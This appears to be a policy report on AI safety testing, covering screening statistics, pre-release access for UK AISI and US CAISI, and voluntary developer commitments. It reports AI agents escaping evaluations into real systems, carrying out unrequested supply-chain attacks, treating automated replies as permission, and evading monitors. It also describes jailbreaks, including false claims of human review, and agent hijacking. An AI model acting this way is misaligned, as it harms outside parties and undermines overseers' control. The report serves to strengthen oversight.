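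Outsiders cannot check a secret result, so the world could be hurrying to migrate to new cryptographic systems because of an error. That would be embarrassing but not very wasteful, since quantum computers already made the migration necessary. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the old systems are already being replaced, unless it breaks all the replacements too (quoted in Willison, 2026).

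Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer and member of the review group, wants AI companies to give academics access to their strongest models and to publish failed attacks. Publishing failed attacks should be easy to agree to. If a company has spent a million dollars trying to break ML-KEM and failed, saying so helps everyone decide what to trust and gives attackers little. Giving academics access conflicts with the new safeguards, because a model that refuses to help attack widely used ciphers will also refuse the people who test them. Mythos Preview at first refused even the AES work. Trusted access for cryptographers, like the programmes for network defenders, would be a reasonable compromise.

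Saying too little can also do harm. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who saw the lattice results early, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) puts more of the blame on commentators who would not wait for the papers. Kobeissi's view is more convincing, because Anthropic could have prevented most of the alarm by saying a few days earlier that no system in use was at risk.

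The companies could say which systems the undisclosed weaknesses affect and whether an attack needs a quantum computer, while withholding the method. Each detail would help a rival narrow its search, but Prince has already revealed much about which systems are affected. The companies could also show their work in confidence to the review group, which assessed the lattice papers before publication. In their joint statement, they do not mention any check of the findings by an outside cryptographer, so for now the public has only the word of two AI companies and the US government.

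## Why passing a screening can give false reassurance

A model passes a screening if testers find no dangerous capability in it, or if they find one and judge the safeguards good enough. It can still do harm if the testers missed a capability, the developer changed the model after the test, the safeguards fail once the public has it, or the harm is of a kind that nobody tested for. There are documented cases of all four, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

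### Capabilities that testers miss

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target when it tested GPT-6 Astra. But on 1 December, UK AISI reported that Astra had reached the goal in every run it completed on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range so far. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with automated defences, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. Nobody had planted a way in, and the models received a goal but no hints, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

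UK AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, had reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

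This is an imperfect example of a wrong pass. OpenAI had already rated Astra "Critical", so nobody had called it harmless, and Irregular's hardened targets may have been tougher than UK AISI's. On Zero Energy, a main Windows protection was off, the software lacked recent patches, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers from the start. Still, anyone who took Irregular's result as the limit of Astra's abilities would have underestimated them.

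Testers also miss capabilities by stopping too early. UK AISI has found that the longer a task would take a skilled person, the more computing a model needs to do it. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million, which is generous for a puzzle, would have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

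A model can fail a test for reasons other than a lack of ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of test runs that found problems including refusals and faulty tools, either of which can lower a score. Even sound choices about method can affect the results. When several countries' testing bodies ran a joint exercise, UK AISI pointed to earlier exercises in which small changes of method had greatly changed the results.

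Short testing periods make these problems worse. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. OpenAI reports that Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found to be substantial evidence either way, partly because the testing period was so short.

UK AISI had four days, from 10 to 13 November, to test GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy before its mid-November release, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so about six consecutive runs would fit into four days. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, so only two would fit. Testers can run many copies at once, but a task that takes a single copy a week still would not finish in time. Four days also leaves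 little time to notice a faulty router, fix it and start again.

### What a few attempts can show

Even a well-designed test gives an uncertain answer if testers run it only a few times. When a model fails all of n attempts, the highest true success rate still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This calculation gives 26 per cent for ten attempts, the figure that applied to Claude Opus 4.6, and 9.5 per cent for 30. For 30 or more attempts, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

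The uncertainty is just as large when a model sometimes succeeds. The table gives 95 per cent ranges for several results, with a one-sided limit where all attempts failed or all succeeded.

| Result | True success rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| 0 of 30 | Up to 9.5% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | At least 78% |

The two middle results are for the earlier and later versions of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones". Their ranges overlap so much that this test alone could not show that the later version was better. Smaller differences are even weaker evidence. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported three, a difference too small to be meaningful.

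An attacker can also try many more times than a tester. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt. A tester who makes ten attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no successes (0.95¹⁰). An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The attacker would spend about $1,000 if each attempt cost $10, which is roughly what UK AISI paid for a long run on its puzzles.

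The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that failures do not alert the victim, which may overstate the attacker's chances. It also assumes that the 5 per cent applies to the attacker's particular target. A model that always succeeds on one task in 20 and never on the other 19 also averages 5 per cent, but retrying those 19 gains nothing. Readers who see only the average cannot tell this model from one that succeeds 5 per cent of the time on every task, though one is far more dangerous than the other to a target chosen in advance.

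### How much a pass lowers the risk

The value of a pass also depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous before anyone tested it. Suppose 30 of every 100 models at a given stage of development have a dangerous capability, and a test detects 80 per cent of these models and never flags a harmless one. The test catches 24 of the 30 dangerous models and misses six. Those six pass along with the 70 harmless models, so six of the 76 models that pass, or about 8 per cent, are dangerous.

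In general, if c is the share of models with the capability and s is the share of those that the test detects, the chance that a model has the capability despite passing is

c(1 − s) / [c(1 − s) + (1 − c)]

| Share of models with the capability | Test detects 50% | Test detects 80% | Test detects 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| 70% | 54% | 32% | 10% |

In the example, a pass cuts the risk from 30 per cent to 8, a useful reduction. But passing the same test becomes less reassuring as models improve. If 70 per cent of the next generation have the capability, nearly a third of the models that pass will have it, even though the test works as well as before. Officials who remember that the test was reliable two years ago may not notice this change.

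Both numbers in the calculation are hard to estimate. Testers have recently underestimated the first. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 exceeded UK AISI's forecasts even though the institute kept raising them through the year. The second number, the share of dangerous models that a test detects, is even harder to measure because testers would need a set of models that they already knew were dangerous. They could estimate it roughly by retesting released models with better tools and larger budgets, then counting how many of the abilities they found had appeared in the original tests.

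### Models that change after the test

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a model that changed. UK AISI tested one version before its April announcement and a stronger one by May. Developers also sell several products based on one model and may not fully test each one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with a setting that uses more parallel computing. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could affect the risk.

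That saves a lot of duplicate work and is probably fine for most hazards. Hacking is an exception, because a model can usually check whether an exploit has worked and discard failed attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success. Ten independent attempts would then have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one success. A product that uses more computation on each answer should therefore have its own cyber tests.

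A model can also become more dangerous without any change to it. UK AISI acknowledged that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve on the Zero Energy results. Customers can add all of these after release, and more people can afford large budgets as token prices fall. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. UK AISI has usually stopped attempts at "The Last Ones" at 100 million tokens.

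A developer deciding whether to release a model should therefore consider what a well-funded user could do with it in a year or two, as well as what it did in the test. This matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them when somebody builds a better scaffold.

UK AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the set of tests. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a new version will pass or fail the same tests as the old one, and a safeguard that worked on one version may not work on the next.

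### Safeguards that fail after release

OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by pointing out that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber work, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a fair point, since UK AISI had deliberately switched the safeguards off, but it means that public safety depends on whether the safeguards hold.

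Safeguards do not always hold. Amazon researchers got past some of Claude Fable 5's filters after its release, although Anthropic disputes that they reached anything dangerous. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version that the public received.

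UK AISI found some way to bypass every system it tested, although safeguards have improved. In December 2025, the British government's science and technology department (DSIT) announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Several hours is not long for a skilled team, and anyone it shared the jailbreak with could use it immediately.

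Repeated attempts make a high safeguard score less reassuring, just as they do a low capability score. OpenAI tested Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack someone else's model. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of these attacks, up from 96.23 per cent earlier. If the attacks were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed fell from about 98 per cent to 19 per cent. That is a real achievement, but the chance rises to 88 per cent over 1,000 attacks. For jailbreaks spread over several messages, OpenAI sensibly reports how often the model withstands a whole series of attempts as well as single ones.

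### Harm that lay outside the test

A test can be accurate and still leave out the behaviour that causes trouble. OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra was more obedient than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as bypassing a security control, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

UK AISI then gave the models very hard simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Without being asked, Astra completed an attack on open-source software outside the challenge in 29.2 per cent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The attacks reached no real systems, and OpenAI's filters for blocking such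 activity were off.

Astra therefore behaved about twice as well as Sol in one test and nearly five times worse in the other. Both results can be right, because in ordinary coding, attacking somebody is seldom the only apparent way to finish a task. The second test also counts completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. Some of the gap may come from Astra succeeding where Sol would have tried and failed, although the harm to victims is the same either way.

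The instructions greatly affected how often Astra attacked. In an earlier round, it attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The true rate for the second figure is perhaps 0.05 to 1.4 per cent. Clear instructions take little effort and everyone who runs agents should write them, but they help only against behaviour that somebody has thought to forbid. Asking for permission is a weak safeguard if no person answers. Astra often asked before it attacked, received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

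It is hard to say how often Astra would do this outside a simulation, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. UK AISI concluded only that it was "possible". Its evaluations also covered only a few kinds of bad behaviour, chosen partly because similar behaviour had already occurred.

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, is suspicious of OpenAI's better results. Several kinds of misbehaviour fell from a high rate in GPT-5.6 to almost nothing in Astra. In a comment quoted by Transformer, he said this looked like "papering over specific problems" without changing what drives them. UK AISI's simulation partly supports him, since it found a related problem in a setting that OpenAI's own tests had not covered, but Astra's improvement on ordinary work could still be real.

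### Harm that comes before release

A check at release controls what customers can do with a model, but it doesn't prevent harm that the model causes while its developer or a tester is using it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of the company's cyber evaluations and into Hugging Face's systems. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three organisations after a mistake left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet.

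UK AISI then had its own incident, described in its *Incident Report*. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's human maintainer rejected it. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm.

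Sol's two actions came in a single run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's, out of 43 (21 per cent). That figure is not a reliable general rate, because the nine runs are not independent evidence and some runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused things that an earlier one had left behind.

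To see what a capable attacker could do with the model, the testers had switched off the filters and allowed internet access, both of which were common practice. OpenAI notes that the agents were authorised to attack only the simulated network, but that nobody had told them explicitly how they could use the internet. Testing under these conditions is informative but dangerous, and the danger grows with the model's ability. UK AISI admits that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough.

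It discovered the incident on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but the activity had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring detected the activity, because no system was monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. Because agents work at machine speed, a more capable one might have finished what it was trying to do in those three days.

No test at release could have prevented these incidents, because they depended on the decision to start a particular run of a particular model with those tools and that connection to the outside world.

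Guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October recommends assessing the risk before a training run or evaluation, and starting only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with that risk. It advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, and to keep agents away from the systems that monitor them. It defines a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident, and encourages developers to report near misses too, according to the National Law Review. Serious incidents are few, so near misses would give testers far more to learn from. But the guidance's ten practices are voluntary, and the leaders who judge the risk are usually those who want the run to go ahead.

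### How to make a pass more informative

Repeating a test can reduce many of these errors if the second test is independent of the first. If two independent tests each detect a capability 80 per cent of the time, both miss it only 4 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, adding the second test cuts the share of passed models that are dangerous from 8 per cent to 1.7 per cent. Two tests with the same small budget and the same weak tools tend to miss the same things, so different people should run the second test using different methods. Testers should also repeat tests when a model changes or when much better tools appear.

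Evaluators should spend their budget for repeated runs on tests whose results are still uncertain. UK AISI has published a free tool that keeps running a test while its result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is stable. If a model fails a critical task ten times in a row, evaluators should run it a few hundred more times, but they don't need to rerun Zero Energy after twelve successes.

Stating the confidence behind a result takes almost no effort. A report that gives "0 of 10, so possibly as high as 26 per cent" is much harder to misread than one that gives "0 per cent". UK AISI presents its Zero Energy results as a lower bound, and every report on a capable model should make clear whether its results are a lower or an upper bound.

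A safety margin means acting before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Suppose a developer wants to restrict models before they can reliably complete tasks that take an expert eight hours, and it runs its full tests every six months. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that capability doubles every eight months. At that rate, capability grows by a factor of 2^(6/8), or about 1.7, between tests, so the developer should act when models can complete 4.8-hour tasks. Three months later, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which raises the factor to 2.4 and lowers the threshold for action to 3.3 hours. A margin based on last year's trend can therefore be too small when the developer applies it.

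Weak tests require an even larger margin. Testing with a small token budget understated the leading models' time horizon about sevenfold, so a developer that relied on such a test would need to act when the measured horizon reached about 28 minutes, which would restrict many models that pose no threat. Paying for the longer test is much better than widening the margin, because unnecessary restrictions harm legitimate users. The margin should cover only the uncertainty that better testing cannot remove.

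Monitoring after release can catch problems that testers did not foresee. OpenAI now monitors for misbehaviour whenever customers use Astra with tools, much as it does inside the company. But according to OpenAI's own evidence, Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misconduct than Sol's did, and the model can sometimes evade the monitors when told to try. Monitoring is also useless for open-weight models, and Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects those models to gain during 2027 the abilities that solved Zero Energy.

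Testers should also list what they did not test. UK AISI did this for Zero Energy, which had no security team watching the network, no cloud services, no real users, and no measurement of how much the models would help a human attacker. The list let Haigh warn organisations to revisit their defences while adding that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. OpenAI's expanded account of the limits of its alignment tests for Astra explained that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Customers needed that explanation when they got the model, but OpenAI added it on 9 September, six days after the release.

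## What voluntary cooperation by developers can and cannot secure

In the United States and Britain, government testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Some developers have given them deep access, including to models without safeguards and the private reasoning of monitoring systems. But a developer can withhold its next model, a government can discourage developers from sharing their models, and some developers have never offered access.

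### What developers have handed over

The fullest public account of such cooperation concerns biology. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI was building for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so the testers could keep trying. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI looked for ways through the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tried again.

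UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described configuration mistakes that let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI corrected these and retrained some of its filters. By the end of the testing, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before the jailbreak worked. Although testers with this much inside information can't show how easily a criminal would get past the safeguards, they can find flaws that an outsider might need months to discover.

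Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI similar access to the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the testers could see the classifiers' scores in real time, so they could tell how close each attack had come. They found that they could get material past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed it, and Anthropic fixed this flaw. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised whole harmful exchanges. Anthropic then redesigned the safeguards, because similar attacks would still have worked if it had patched only that one.

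CAISI's best-documented success was with ChatGPT agent. CAISI staff found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time. It could take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early and learned how it was built, but it attacked the released version, so the flaws were not caught before launch.

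Early access can also help people who will never use the model. UK AISI was the only non-American body allowed to assess the safety of Claude Mythos Preview, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, and it published its findings within a week. The British government cited the findings in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders. Companies deciding whether to spend money on defences could use an independent assessment instead of relying only on Anthropic's description of its own product.

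Developers' cooperation with government testers extends well beyond a few showcase projects. A written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page said that UK AISI had tested over 30 models and that its findings had led to changes in models before release. However, these accounts come from companies and governments that want the partnerships to look useful, and most of the fixes they describe are ones the companies had good reason to make anyway. Neither OpenAI's account nor Anthropic's gives an example of a launch postponed because of a government tester's findings.

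### The developer chooses which models, and when

In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that Anthropic had let UK AISI test Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic did not let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before releasing it to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received the model (TNW, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

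Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, played down the loss in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps" and gave GPT-6 Astra as an example. A body with limited staff should concentrate on large jumps, but UK AISI can't judge whether a model represents one without access to it.

If developers choose which models to submit, the test record may not represent the models they release. A company that expected one model in five to do badly could submit the other four and have a clean record. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1, since American testers had access, but readers of UK AISI's published results cannot rule it out for developers in general.

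Late access is better than none, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that testers then miss the period when the developer can still change the safeguards before launch. This matters less for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations can use, than for a model on general sale. Developers also control when their documentation is published, which is how OpenAI was able to publish its fuller account of Astra's alignment tests after releasing the model.

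The public can seldom tell who is cooperating. In January 2026, an MP asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Gemini 3 from Google DeepMind. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on the models it could test, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). He gave much the same answer about xAI's Grok in March (Narayan (2026), in *Grok*). Yet after the Mythos announcement, the government told Parliament, in a claim outsiders can't check, that the institute had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*).

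This secrecy removes much of the pressure on developers to take part. A company that withholds a model from a voluntary programme risks mainly its reputation, and only if people find out. A list of the models a government received before release would reveal very little to an attacker, though there may be good reasons to keep the test results confidential.

The American arrangements have the same weakness. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. After the June 2026 executive order, CAISI expected to keep evaluating models, but it was unclear whether the center could still share its findings with the public, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

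### Promises that depend on competitors

A developer can also change the rules it has set for itself. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for the model it was building. In February 2026, it replaced this promise with a policy under which it need not pause unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. Foxxe Labs' *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount* attributes the change to competition.

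The change is defensible because if a careful company stops while its competitors carry on, it loses its influence over the technology and the public gains little safety. But the new condition lets a company keep going when the race is close, which is when it is most likely to cut corners. The company also has to estimate its own lead, despite having a financial interest in the estimate.

OpenAI's clause on competitors' releases lets it relax its safeguards in some circumstances, but only if another developer has actually released a system, which makes the clause narrower than Anthropic's condition. Both companies have made some of their precautions depend on how cautious other developers are.

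Suppose each of five developers independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a costly safeguard for a year. The chance that all five keep it is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, which leaves a 23 per cent chance that at least one will drop it. Unconditional promises may limit the damage to that developer, but conditional ones may permit the other four to follow, so one company's decision can weaken safeguards across the industry.

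Unconditional promises are not reliable either. Anthropic abandoned a strict promise by publishing a new document, and no outsider could prevent it. A modest commitment that a company will keep under pressure may be worth more than an ambitious one that it will rewrite, but customers can't know in advance which kind they have.

### Who takes part

The table shows how patchy participation is. It covers agreements CAISI had announced by May 2026 and the companies that attended the White House's December meeting for signatories of its AI accord.

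| Developer | Agreement with CAISI | Testing by UK AISI before release | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Since 2024 | Yes | Signed |
| Anthropic | Since 2024 | Yes, but not Mythos 5.1 | Signed |
| Google | Since May 2026 | Yes, including Gemini 3 | Signed |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Since May 2026 | Government will not say | Signed |
| Microsoft | Since May 2026 | Research partnership since May 2026 | Not at the meeting |
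| Meta | None announced | Government will not say | Signed |
| Moonshot AI and DeepSeek | None announced | No, tested once public | Not at the meeting |

Testers don't need permission to study an open-weight model. They can download it, remove its safeguards and run it for as long as they like, which in some ways is better access than they get from OpenAI. This let UK AISI and CAISI assess Kimi K3 together without the kind of agreement they have with American companies. But a developer can't recall a model once its weights are public, so access before release would be most valuable for open-weight models. Voluntary agreements are least likely to cover these models.

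The White House's framework for covered frontier models does not address this gap, because it applies only to closed models. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that the framework "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, according to TechCentral.ie. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models. Developers that do not participate avoid both the questions and the delay.

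Testers may be unable to examine everything that willing developers could share. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN that CAISI lacks the companies' staff and computing power (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). She thought the new agreements could help by giving it more resources. Those resources would be useful, but they would make CAISI more dependent on the firms it tests. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards required special versions of the product and regular time from OpenAI's engineers. A company that wanted less scrutiny could stop providing such help while still honouring an agreement to hand over its model.

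### How government conduct affects cooperation

Developers also have to decide whether they can trust the government. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The government generally reserves this label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries and had reportedly never publicly applied it to an American firm, according to News Anyway (2026).

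Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. A federal appeals court refused to suspend it in April, but a federal judge suspended it with a preliminary injunction. Other officials wanted Mythos, the company's newest model. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in May that the White House was looking for a way to let agencies use Mythos despite the ban on their using Anthropic's products.

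On 5 June, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that some policy experts saw it as a response to the dispute. The directive gives companies a reason to leave out these limits, which are a voluntary safeguard. There is still a fair argument for such a rule, because a private company should not be able to overrule elected leaders during a war.

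Anthropic's agreement with CAISI continued despite the dispute, which could also have discouraged the company from showing the government its models at all. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted a spokesperson in May who called the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing". Cooperation between technical teams can evidently survive a bitter argument between their leaders. CAISI's position in the Commerce Department rather than the Pentagon may have helped, although Commerce imposed its own restrictions on Anthropic in June.

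Those restrictions made later government requests to other developers less clearly voluntary. The export-control order of 12 June required Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models for everyone. While they were still unavailable, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied. It may well have agreed with the request on its merits, but it had also just seen a competitor suspend two models after a government order.

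By July, Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of trusted partners reportedly needed government approval too. According to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, a White House official insisted that participation was "voluntary" and that the government did not approve releases. If both accounts are accurate, the companies are free to refuse but have strong reasons not to. Those reasons make cooperation more dependable for the administration in office, but the companies get few of the protections a law would normally provide, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

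### The dispute over British access

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior US administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article appears in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The evidence for the request is therefore fairly good, although nobody has published its wording.

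The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The American official said that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". This statement is hard to reconcile with an abrupt change of practice. UK AISI had tested Astra before its release at the start of September. That fits the policy only if American testers had already finished with the model or if officials applied the rule unevenly.

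It is also unclear whether the request explains why UK AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released that model more than three weeks before Politico's article and said it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Mint took this to mean the company was following the request. Anthropic might instead have been following limits it had already agreed with the government for Mythos models in general. Either way, UK AISI lost access without breaking its agreement.

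Washington did have a plausible security reason. A model with its filters off is dangerous to store, and each testing site is another place where someone could steal it or an agent could act against outsiders, as happened at UK AISI in July. But American testers face these dangers too, and the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

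Requiring every model to go through American testers first creates practical difficulties. CAISI would test before UK AISI despite having a much smaller budget. If its review took the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows and the company launched the next day, UK AISI would have no time to test the model before release. Testing in parallel would avoid this and let each government check the other's results.

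The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. In November, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it, so at least one company was still providing access.

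Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, had gone further in September, calling any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious" because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The quick reversal counts against his timetable but supports his reasoning. Narayan credited a summit with King Charles III for helping to restore access, and a testing programme that depends on such help is insecure.

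### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what Trump calls super intelligence. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force, and concerns the companies' internal controls more than government testing. On 3 December, officials and the signatories set dates for some of its main parts, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters.

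| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| By 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor whether models behave as intended in critical areas |
| By 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| By 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

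The controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. This is a sensible priority after the Hugging Face incident, which no test at release could have prevented. An auditor inside the company could see the logs, near misses and decisions to go ahead with a risky run. Government testers who receive a finished model for a few days see almost none of this.

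The accord is also unfinished, since the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls. An auditor that starts without such standards has little to measure the company against and may help write the rules it will then apply. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Financial auditing has the same conflict, but laws, professional standards and the threat of lawsuits limit the damage there.

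The milestones that Reuters reported do not require companies to publish their auditors' findings, and they carry no penalty for missing a date. The commitment on board committees is weaker than the one on auditors, since each company need only "aim" to hold the meeting. Dates are still an improvement on a general pledge, because in February anyone will be able to ask the six companies whether they have an auditor and whether the committee has met, although it will be much harder to find out how good the auditor was.

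### Deeper access or dependable access

People who prefer voluntary terms argue that a law would give government testers shallower access. Lawmakers would have to list what companies must provide, and in 2024 few would have thought to include live classifier scores or the reasoning of a monitoring model. A company facing penalties might hand over only what the law required, through its lawyers. Anthropic gave government testers a list of weaknesses it already knew about, which it would probably have been more reluctant to share with an agency that could fine it.

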